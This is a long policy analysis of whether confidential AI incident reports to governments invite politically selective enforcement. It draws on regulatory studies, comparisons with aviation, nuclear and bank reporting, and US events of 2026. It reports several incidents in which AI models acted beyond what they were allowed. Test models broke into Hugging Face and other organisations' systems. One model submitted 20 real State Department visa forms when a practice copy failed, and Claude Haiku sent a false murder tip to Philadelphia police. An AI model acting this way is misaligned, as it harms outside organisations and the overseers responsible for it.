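Pozen writes that the vast majority of people who leak classified information have no interest in reporting wrongdoing, though career staff sometimes leak to expose abuses. But a hostile leaker can still reveal something the public ought to know. If an official leaks a critic's dangerous failure and hides the same failure at a friendly company, the public benefits from learning about it even though the official is treating the critic unfairly.

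Publicity can also help an agency resist political pressure. In one case Zhang studied, other government departments opposed an antitrust investigation of China Telecom and China Unicom, two powerful state-owned companies. The antitrust agency announced the investigation on television, partly to pressure the companies and partly to make it harder for those departments to protect them.

Stricter secrecy could therefore make one kind of abuse harder to detect. If a senior official buried a serious incident report from a friendly developer, the developer would have no reason to complain and its competitors would not know about it. The public might learn of it only if someone in the office leaked the report.

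## How common politically selective enforcement is

Cases such as the NRA's insurers and Pulte's mortgage referrals cannot show how often officials treat people or companies differently for political reasons, because the worst-looking cases get the most attention. To look for a pattern, researchers compare how one agency treats hundreds or thousands of companies. They usually measure companies' political activity by their campaign donations or lobbying, which companies have to disclose. The main studies do not measure whether agencies are harsher on companies that criticise them.

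### Companies with friends in politics

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, compared inspections at 63 privately operated nuclear plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. The big spenders complied less with the rules, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) monitored them less. Gordon and Hafer argue that heavy spending signals that a company will fight the agency's decisions politically, so the agency picks easier targets. This explanation does not involve party loyalty. Because companies choose how much to spend, the big spenders may also have differed in other ways that affected inspections.

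The same problem affects *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014). Correia found that companies with long-term political connections, through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and paid lower penalties when they did. Donations to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC had the largest effect.

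Those politicians have their own electoral reasons to intervene. Mehta and Zhao (2020), in *Politician careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct*, found that members of the congressional committees that oversee the SEC were 31% more likely to lose re-election after the SEC acted against a company in their area. Companies in these members' districts faced fewer enforcement actions and smaller penalties than other companies. Mehta and Zhao inferred the politicians' influence from these outcomes and did not observe anyone pressing the agency. A company could also benefit because of its location, regardless of what it said about the government.

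Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, dealt better with the problem that companies choose whether to donate. They looked at companies that had donated to either the winner or the loser of a congressional election decided by less than five percentage points. The results of such close elections are partly luck, and so is which donors end up with a connection to a member of Congress. The sample covered 4,805 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 1980 and 2010.

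The Environmental Protection Agency investigated the two groups about equally often, and their pollution was similar, but the companies with winning candidates received fewer and smaller penalties under the Clean Air Act. On average, 57% of a company's candidates in close races won. When that share was 32 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, total penalties were about 4.4% lower, or about $34,000 on the average yearly bill of $777,000. But the percentage depends on how the calculation treats zeros, because most companies paid no penalty in most years.

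### Companies on the wrong side

In *Partisan bias in securities enforcement*, Steel followed companies as control of the SEC passed from one party to the other. He found little sign of bias in the opening of investigations, which career staff could do without political appointees' approval. Enforcement actions do need that approval, and he found that a typical move towards the party controlling the SEC made them less likely. For a company that otherwise had an even chance of facing an action, such a move cut that chance by 19% or 23%, depending on the method. The enforcement result relies mainly on one change of government, from Obama to Trump.

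Pandey, Shen and Wu (2024), in *Partisan Regulatory Actions*, found almost the reverse. They classified 2,143 large companies by which party the chief executive gave more money to, and examined 27,227 firm-years from 2000 to 2014. The SEC investigated about 5.8% of companies a year. The rate was one percentage point higher for companies whose chief executive favoured the party out of power, a relative increase of about 17%. Yet these companies were no more likely to face a public enforcement release, and investigations of them were less likely to lead to one, which suggests the SEC was opening weaker cases against them.

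The two studies' findings may differ partly because they cover different years. Pandey and colleagues' enforcement data end in 2015, before the change of government that produced most of Steel's result. But both studies cover the change from Bush to Obama, and their findings on investigations still differ. Pandey and colleagues also found no effect on investigations when they classified companies by corporate donations instead of the chief executive's personal donations.

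Career staff open the investigations, so if Pandey and colleagues are right, staff are not fully insulated from politics. The study suggests that staff may adjust their work to the partisan preferences they expect from the commissioners. Staff who do so are unlikely to obstruct a selective case.

The best evidence that officials punish companies for supporting the other party comes from trade. In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,015 applications, of which officials approved 14.6%. It used donations from the 2016 election, at least two years before the tariffs, so companies could not have donated to get an exemption. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points,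 and the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points.

An approval added about $51 million to the value of a typical company. The 3.40-point reduction in the chance of approval therefore cost a company with a pending application roughly $1.7 million on average (0.034 × $51 million). Officials imposed this cost by turning down applications, without accusing the companies of anything.

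Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals in a similar programme for steel and aluminium tariffs, which an inspector general monitored. The two programmes differed in other ways too, so the monitoring may not explain the different results. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers acknowledge that their findings are specific to a single administration.

Investors seem to expect favours for political allies more than punishment for opponents. In March 2025 the SEC moved the power to open formal investigations from its nonpartisan enforcement director to its politically appointed commissioners, most of whom were Republicans. *The Market Value of Political Alignment* (Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi, 2026) tracked the shares of 766 companies over the next three days. Companies with Republican-leaning chief executives gained 0.7% relative to the market, while those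 with Democratic-leaning ones did not lose a statistically significant amount. These results are evidence only of what investors believed, and other news could also have moved prices over those few days.

### Why favours are weak evidence about critics

Most of the studies cannot show whether agencies treat critics more harshly than neutral companies, because they compare political friends with everyone else, and Heitz and colleagues compare two groups of donors. If an agency acts on 16% of its friends' violations and 20% of everyone else's, it may be treating critics like neutral companies, or it may be acting on 40% of critics' violations and less than 20% of neutral companies'.

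Favouring a company and punishing a critic also have different motives. A senator who calls an agency for a local employer wants to help that employer, and may not care what other companies say about the government. Favours are also safer for officials, because a company that escapes a fine does not sue, whereas a punished critic has lawyers and a reason to look for evidence of bias.

Officials can pressure companies through leniency alone if companies lose it by speaking out. But a company that donates to politicians can criticise an agency and keep its allies in Congress. To show that criticism leads to worse treatment, researchers would have to follow companies before and after they spoke out, and compare them with similar companies that stayed quiet.

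The measured differences are also much smaller than the invented ones in the earlier example, where criticism cost a company with a possible one-time loss of $50 million about $33 million. If criticism instead raised the company's chance of an investigation by one percentage point, as political mismatch did in Pandey and colleagues' data, it would cost the company about $0.5 million a year.

However, an average can hide severe treatment of a few companies. If the SEC had singled out ten outspoken critics among 2,143 companies, the average would have barely changed. Frontier developers are few and prominent, so they may have more in common with those ten than with the typical company.

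Reuters (2025) identified at least 247 people and organisations that President Trump or his appointees had singled out by name for retribution. It included only acts that were aimed at specific targets and showed evidence of intent to punish. A second, broader group brought the total to at least 470, according to the version on the Pulitzer Prizes website. This is strong evidence that the administration often punished opponents. But many of the targets were federal employees, prosecutors, universities or media outlets. The count also leaves out critics whom the government ignored, so it cannot be used to estimate a company's chance of becoming a target.

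*Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (Claypool, 2026) found that federal agencies had cancelled or frozen enforcement against 166 corporations in the first year of Trump's second term. Claypool works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes this retreat from enforcement. The group reported that 55 of the corporations had ties to the administration, such as donations to the inauguration or the White House ballroom, and listed no such ties for the other 111. Judging whether 55 is disproportionately high would require knowing how many of the companies still facing enforcement had ties.

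### What changed when the SEC published its letters

*Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement* (Hutton, Shu and Zheng, 2020) bears directly on confidentiality. It compares the periods before and after the SEC began posting its "comment letters" online in 2005, along with companies' replies. SEC staff use these letters to question a company's accounts or ask for better disclosure. Previously, outsiders could see them only by filing a records request.

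Companies that donated more to politicians were less likely to receive a letter when the letters were hard to obtain, but more likely to receive one after publication began. The SEC also became 12.9% more likely to write to companies whose accounts later turned out to need correcting. Hutton and colleagues concluded that public scrutiny had made the staff work harder and resist political influence.

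A 2002 law that made the SEC review every company at least once every three years might also explain the change. To check, Hutton and colleagues looked separately at the years between that law and the publication of the SEC's letters. The SEC remained reluctant to write to connected companies until its letters became public.

Their result may also explain why Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that politically connected companies received more comment letters than others, which matches the pattern after publication. They inferred that these companies had not captured the SEC. Troubled companies may also spend more on politics, which would produce the same pattern without any change in the SEC's behaviour. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* reports that about half of SEC investigations involve companies that lobby, more than double the rate of lobbying among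 companies in general. But higher political spending by troubled companies would not explain why donors received fewer letters before publication.

The comment letters show which companies the agency chose to question, whereas a developer's safety report shows only what the company admitted. To detect selective enforcement based on these reports, outsiders would need both the admissions and a record of how officials responded to each one.

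### Reporting systems with few known abuses

Governments have collected sensitive safety information for decades in other industries, and some of those systems have produced little known political abuse.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nuclear event notices | Bank examinations | AI reports in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Pilots, controllers and other staff, by choice | Plant operators, by law | Government examiners, from the bank's records | Developers, by law |
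| Recipient | NASA | NRC | Federal and state bank regulators, including DFS | Office of Emergency Services; DFS |
| Main enforcer | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | NRC | The same regulators | Attorneys General |
| Protection from penalties | Substantial | Little | Little | None specific to the reports |
| What the public sees | Reports without names | Notices naming the plant | Formal orders, but not examination reports | Anonymised yearly totals |
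| Volume | About 100,000 a year | Several hundred a year | Roughly 3,000 to 4,000 a year | First official totals due in January 2027 |

#### Aviation

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

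A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA writes their name and contact details on a strip attached to the form. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the pilot, and remove identifying details from the report, so NASA no longer has a name that could leak. NASA adds many of these reports to a public database.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports on with the name attached. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake in another way, it can still find that he broke a rule. But he can avoid a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, he had no violation in the previous five years, and he produces the strip to prove that he reported within ten days.

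NASA has received more than two million confidential aviation safety reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is NASA's own claim, but widespread abuse would be hard to hide. If the FAA charged a pilot over something he had told only NASA, he would know where the information came from, and his union would have good reason to publicise the breach. Officials also gain little politically by punishing an airline pilot, which partly explains the good record.

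#### Nuclear power

When something goes wrong at an American nuclear plant, the operator must phone the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event. The NRC posts most of these notices on its website with the plant's name, usually within days, but withholds sensitive security information. For many events, operators must also send a fuller written report within 60 days, and the NRC normally publishes that too.

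Reporting gives the operator no immunity, although the NRC treats minor violations more leniently when the operator finds and fixes them itself. The NRC also publishes its more serious enforcement decisions online by name, so an official cannot threaten to leak them once they are posted. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists, for example, a violation notice issued to the Palisades plant in Michigan in February 2015 over its workers' radiation exposure.

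Public records also let outsiders look for uneven enforcement. In 2013, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how consistently the NRC identified and resolved violations. From 2000 to 2012, nuclear plants in the western region had more than two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as those in the Southeast, according to a news report in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Nuclear Power Plants*. The gap suggests that regional offices applied the rules differently, but not that politics was the reason.

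Nuclear regulation isn't entirely free of politically selective enforcement. Gordon and Hafer found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored companies less if they spent heavily on politics. Event notices contain only what operators report, and inspectors still decide where to look for unreported problems.

#### Banking

Bank examiners inspect a bank's loans, management and risk controls every 12 to 18 months and give it a confidential rating. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, which implies roughly 3,000 to 4,000 examinations a year. Regulators keep the results secret because news of a poor rating could start a run on the bank. They can penalise a bank for what they find, and they publish formal enforcement orders, but they settle many problems privately.

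Bank examination is the most similar of the three to AI reporting, because in both cases officials hold damaging, confidential information about named companies. DFS already examines banks in New York. There is little public evidence that examiners use their files to punish banks for criticising the government, but this lack of evidence is hard to interpret because examination records are secret. A bank generally may not publish its own examination report or rating, even to show that a regulator treated it unfairly.

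If outsiders eventually learn of half of all abuses, there is only a 3% chance (0.5^5) that five abuses would all stay hidden. If they learn of just one in 100, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 abuses would all stay hidden. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence that abuse is rare in aviation, where the victim would notice and could complain, than in banking.

Bank regulators have kept other kinds of pressure hidden for years. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, sent private letters asking banks to pause or hold back from cryptocurrency business. The letters became public only from December 2024, after a lawsuit backed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The regulator had serious reasons for caution, because a large exchange collapsed in late 2022 and two banks with many cryptocurrency customers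 failed the following spring. The letters show that a bank regulator can privately press many companies before outsiders can judge whether it acted fairly, but they are not evidence that it punished critics.

Bank examination files also leak occasionally. In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed confidential documents to a former colleague, by then at Goldman Sachs, who used them in his work for a client. The motive was commercial, and prosecutors charged both men.

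#### Which protections AI reporting shares

California has copied part of the aviation model by sending reports to an emergency office that does not enforce the law. But the office receives the developer's name and may pass the report to the Attorney General, whereas NASA removes the reporter's name and withholds most reports from the FAA. California also gives developers no equivalent of the strip that pilots receive as proof of filing.

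Removing names from safety reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. An anonymous report about flying at the wrong altitude could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a few companies could have filed one about a model that broke into Hugging Face, and most officials would know which company it was. Removing enough detail to hide the developer might also make the report useless for preventing the next incident.

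Like the nuclear system, AI reporting requires a few large companies to report quickly and under their own names. It lacks the public notices that let outsiders compare nuclear plants, although publishing some AI incidents could help attackers.

AI reporting is closest to bank examination in its secrecy, but developers have more freedom to defend themselves than banks do. A developer that suspects bias can usually publish its own report and ask why the state ignored a competitor's similar incident. It also has more to fear than a typical bank or pilot, because frontier developers argue publicly with governments about AI regulation, which gives officials a political motive for selective enforcement that is rare in aviation.

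## What US officials did with AI incident reports in late 2026

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the SI Force publicly rebuked Anthropic over incidents the company had just reported. In the worst known incident, a test model had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. The SI Force called this "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement given exclusively to Axios. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full.

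The episode looks much like what sceptics predicted. A company told officials about its own failure, and they publicly criticised the company almost at once. The administration had already quarrelled with the company over other matters, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described. But a model had also sent false forms to the government, and officials had reason to tell people about that no matter who built the model.

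### From the July incidents to the White House accord

Until October, the public learned about most of these incidents from the companies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

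Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. After the fourth turned up in a batch this scan had missed, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. A company that searches this thoroughly will find more to report than one that does not, so its record will look worse.

In mid-September, OpenAI published six more incidents and a framework for reporting them, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

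The federal government had no comparable public channel. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House's new plan for overseeing powerful models gave companies no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model caused before release. The White House also intended to keep the plan private, and the companies it had consulted were largely relying on memory for what it said. Without a copy of the rules, a developer would struggle to prove that it had followed them, and outsiders could not check whether officials applied them evenly.

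On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The next day the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, it had opened the inquiry in the summer, so Anthropic's October notice cannot have started it. The July incidents might have prompted it, but the companies had announced those publicly.

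### What Anthropic reported in October

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official told Axios that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

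In a second incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The SI Force said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on Wednesday 7 October, the State Department on Thursday and the SI Force on Friday, so it took between one and two and a half weeks to report them.

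No federal statute set a deadline for reporting these incidents. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, but these probably did not qualify, since they caused little harm. The SI Force nevertheless warned companies against "delayed notification" and said that reporting was "not optional". It did not say how soon a report was due, which incidents counted, or what would happen to a company that did not report. An official enforcing a duty this vague could fault a critic for taking ten days to report while accepting the same ten days from a friend as prompt.

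The word "fraudulent" was also a choice. Fraud ordinarily requires an intention to deceive, and the SI Force named no law that Anthropic had broken and no person who had meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic's explanation was that its models sometimes work round an obstacle instead of stopping. "Unauthorised" would have described the visa forms accurately with less suggestion of a crime. But the model did put false information into a government system, and a department that receives fake applications may not much care why the software sent them.

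### Who published first

Officials probably spoke before Anthropic published its own report, but the order is uncertain. Axios' story has two timestamps, 6:47 and 7:34 on Friday evening in Washington, and its updated text says that Anthropic published the report "late Friday". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is timestamped just after noon, more than six hours before the Axios story. However, publishers sometimes set such times by hand, and it would be odd to describe a report that had been online since noon as published "late Friday".

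The Philadelphia police also went public on 9 October. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Axios' story links to local coverage of their account.

The two versions differ more in content than in timing. Anthropic said that some incidents involved federal, state and local agencies, but it did not name the organisations. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Officials named the State Department, gave the number of applications and used the word "fraudulent". Anthropic's report described the incident only as a model submitting "a sensitive form on a real website", and listed it among behaviours with "minimal real-world impact".

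So the officials' version was harsher, but it was also more informative, and the public would have known less without it.

### Why this was not a leak

The SI Force spoke in its own name. The State Department had evidently authorised its account as well. Axios attributed it to an unnamed official, which could suggest a leak, but *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributed it to a department spokesman.

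It is also unclear whether officials revealed anything they had a duty to keep secret. Anthropic reported voluntarily, so the confidentiality rules in the California and New York laws did not apply. The information that someone had submitted 20 bogus applications to the State Department also belonged to the department, which could have found them in its records once it knew where to look. If the department was among the organisations that had asked for anonymity, it was free to change its mind.

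Anthropic was also about to publish its own report, or already had. The report covered four kinds of behaviour across many tests and must have taken more than an afternoon to prepare, so the company had probably already decided to go public when the SI Force told it to provide "immediate and full transparency". Officials could not have blackmailed the company with incidents it was about to announce. They could only influence how the public first heard about the incidents.

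The most likely leak that month concerned subpoenas that the FTC sent to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. The next morning, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) described them, citing "a person familiar" who knew how long the demands were, what the FTC had asked for, and that it planned to make senior executives testify. An FTC official could have known all this, but so could a lawyer for either company. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Even if the source was an official, the disclosure would have been a poor way to punish one company, because it named both rivals and described the same demands for each.

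### The same officials collect reports and investigate companies

Trump had named four officials to lead the SI Force by 4 October. Congress has given the group no authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs.

| Official | Main job | Work for the SI Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs it and helps run a working group on the September accord |
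| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the FTC | Helps lead it while his agency investigates AI companies |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon undersecretary for research and engineering | Is building the system through which developers will report incidents |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce | Helps lead it and works on protecting government systems from AI-powered attacks |

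Ferguson's two positions matter most for selective enforcement because he heads the FTC, which brings deception cases, and will be among the people entitled to discuss any incident reports developers send to the SI Force. The subpoenas asked each company for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for its marketing materials and privacy policies. In a deception case, the FTC would compare the first group with the second.

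The accord could make this easier. It is not binding, but the FTC could treat a broken promise of audits or internal controls as deception, and an incident report might contain the evidence. No official has announced such a case, and the FTC would have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead anyone.

Michael's position is also a problem. He is a senior official at the Pentagon, which had been in a contract dispute with Anthropic, and he will now design the channel through which the company reports its failures. His job covers research and engineering, so he may be a sensible choice technically. But he could decide who receives each report, how long the government keeps it and whether the recipients can see the company's name, which are the choices that protect pilots in NASA's aviation programme.

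One argument for putting these officials in one group is speed. When a model breaks into a hospital or a federal database, intelligence, consumer-protection and cybersecurity agencies may all need to know within hours, and passing a report between separate offices, each with its own rules, would slow the response. One compromise would let everyone see the technical facts immediately but give the company's name only to the officials who have to contact it, although most of the others could probably guess it.

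The SI Force settled little of this at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it adopted a charter, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, and asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but Hoefer notes that these were voluntary. Developers still had no rule that told them what to report, although the SI Force had called reporting compulsory less than a week earlier.

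### Did officials treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike?

The two companies are the obvious pair to compare, because both had disclosed serious incidents and both were under investigation.

| Action | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry, confirmed 30 September | Under investigation | Under investigation |
| SI Force statement, 9 October | Named and criticised | Subject to the general warning |
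| FTC demands for documents, 14 October | More than 50 pages | More than 50 pages |
| FTC demands for testimony, 26 October | Publicly confirmed | Neither confirmed nor ruled out |
| State lawsuits, October and November | Not a defendant | Sued by a group of states and then by California |

The document demands are good evidence of equal treatment, because they went to both companies on the same day and had the same broad scope. They also seem to have been in preparation before Anthropic's notice. Anthropic notified the SI Force on a Friday, and the subpoenas went out the following Wednesday, with a federal holiday in between. If FTC lawyers had started after the notice, they would have had two working days to write more than 100 pages. That was enough time to add a question about visa forms, but probably not to write the whole demand.

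The state lawsuits put OpenAI under legal pressure, but they are not evidence for or against federal favouritism. State attorneys general brought them, and many of those officials are not accountable to the White House's allies.

The SI Force's statement is harder to judge. It singled out Anthropic, but Anthropic was the first company known to have reported an incident to the SI Force, and the incident involved federal systems. OpenAI's July and September disclosures came before the group existed. A fair comparison would require a similar report from a company on better terms with the White House. If the SI Force called that company's conduct "fraudulent" too, Anthropic would have little reason to complain of unequal treatment.

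Philadelphia's police department also publicised the false tip and criticised Anthropic for reporting late, although it had no known quarrel with the company and no role in federal AI policy. This suggests that an agency might react angrily to such an incident without any political motive. The police response does not explain the SI Force's choice of words, since the police did not accuse Anthropic of fraud in the statement that Fortune quoted.

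The best evidence of uneven treatment came later, on 26 October, when an FTC spokesperson told Axios that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic pitched its shares to investors the same day, in what was to be one of the largest public offerings in history. The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies.

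If OpenAI's executives received the same demand, the FTC investigated the rivals equally but did not treat them the same in public. To be even-handed, it could have named every company or none. The timing was also unusually damaging for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had more to lose from bad news than it would have a month later. Anthropic had warned in its offering documents that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus appeared to confirm this.

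There are innocent explanations. The reporter may have asked only about Anthropic. The FTC may have sent the demands when they were ready, and they were not a surprise, because its plan to question executives had been public since 15 October. Anthropic had already told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, and people about to buy its shares had a legitimate interest in knowing that the inquiry was advancing.

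These events look more like a government reacting to real incidents than a campaign against one company. The FTC began investigating before the October notice, covered both rivals and asked them for the same things. Nobody has reported that an official offered Anthropic silence or leniency in exchange for anything. But officials chose the harsher of two accurate-sounding words and named one company when they could have named several, and both choices hurt the developer the administration had been fighting with.

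### Softer treatment in November

The SI Force appears to have reconsidered its approach within about five weeks. At a closed meeting in mid-November, it urged federal agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company that also publishes news, and its account relies on an unnamed administration official, so some details may be wrong.

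If the account is right, officials told agencies that their existing standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information, as economists' models of self-reporting predict. The warning is notable because it came so soon after officials had threatened companies in public.

The change would reduce the risk of selective enforcement only if agencies applied it to everyone. An agency that decided case by case could protect a friendly developer's report and find that a critic's report was late or incomplete. A written rule with clear conditions would be much harder to apply unevenly. The SI Force can recommend a limit on liability but cannot impose one on the FTC or the states.

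Officials could also follow the November advice to the letter and still issue another statement like October's, which imposed no penalty on Anthropic.

### The testing centre's independence

Developers give the federal government other sensitive information besides incident reports. Under an executive order of June 2026, they can volunteer models for testing before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs some of the tests, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, runs others.

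CAISI's staff formally answer to the Commerce Department but, according to a report in November, they also answer informally to the White House. If so, this would weaken Loesel's distinction between White House review of models and voluntary sharing with CAISI, because a developer could not easily choose one without the other.

A White House that has to respond to AI incidents will want to hear from the government's best testers, and staff in many agencies regularly talk to the White House, so informal supervision doesn't prove interference. But an informal conversation may leave no record. If a damaging test result later appeared in an official's speech, a developer would struggle to establish who had passed it on, or whether anyone had been forbidden to.

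### The cryptography notice

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government first, which gave officials another confidential notice to protect. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

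The central details were still secret when the companies made their announcement, but the existence of a problem was less well hidden. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which may have been the first outward sign. The US government had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Both steps served the purpose of the notice because they helped those who needed the warning to act on it.

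The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The companies had not named any algorithm, so this reassuring detail may have come from someone at a company or in a government who told the newspaper more than the companies intended to publish.

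People also had a financial reason to leak this notice early. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, and anyone who knew in advance could have profited by betting on the fall.

It is therefore encouraging that the details stayed secret, especially as at least two governments knew about the discovery. How encouraging depends on how long officials had kept the secret and what they would have gained by revealing it. The notice described a weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in other people's systems, so revealing it would have embarrassed neither company. Leaking the details could also have helped criminals and foreign spies attack the government. Officials who kept this secret may still be willing to reveal a developer's own mistakes.

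## Whether officials need safety reports to punish a developer

Before Anthropic told officials about the visa forms in October, the federal government had acted against it twice that year, both times far more severely. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June a Commerce Department order led the company to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Neither action is known to have begun with a confidential safety report.

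Both cases support a serious objection to the sceptics' argument. A government that wants to hurt a developer can stop buying its products or restrict its exports, and either can cost the developer far more than a fine for a lapse in a safety report. Officials can also subpoena the developer's records. If they already have these tools, confidential reports add little to their power. Ending the reports would then leave governments knowing less about dangerous models while barely protecting developers.

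### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

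Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that these measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

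The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic and now helps lead the SI Force. He relied on the contract talks, the company's statements to the press, and a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. None of this came from a safety report. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president.

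### What the courts decided

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo had complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance".

Lin also found that the government could no longer support its security argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot reach or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government stopped relying on that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had also emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

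Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

The label on Anthropic stayed in place after the ruling because Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under that law, and on 25 September it upheld Hegseth's decision two to one.

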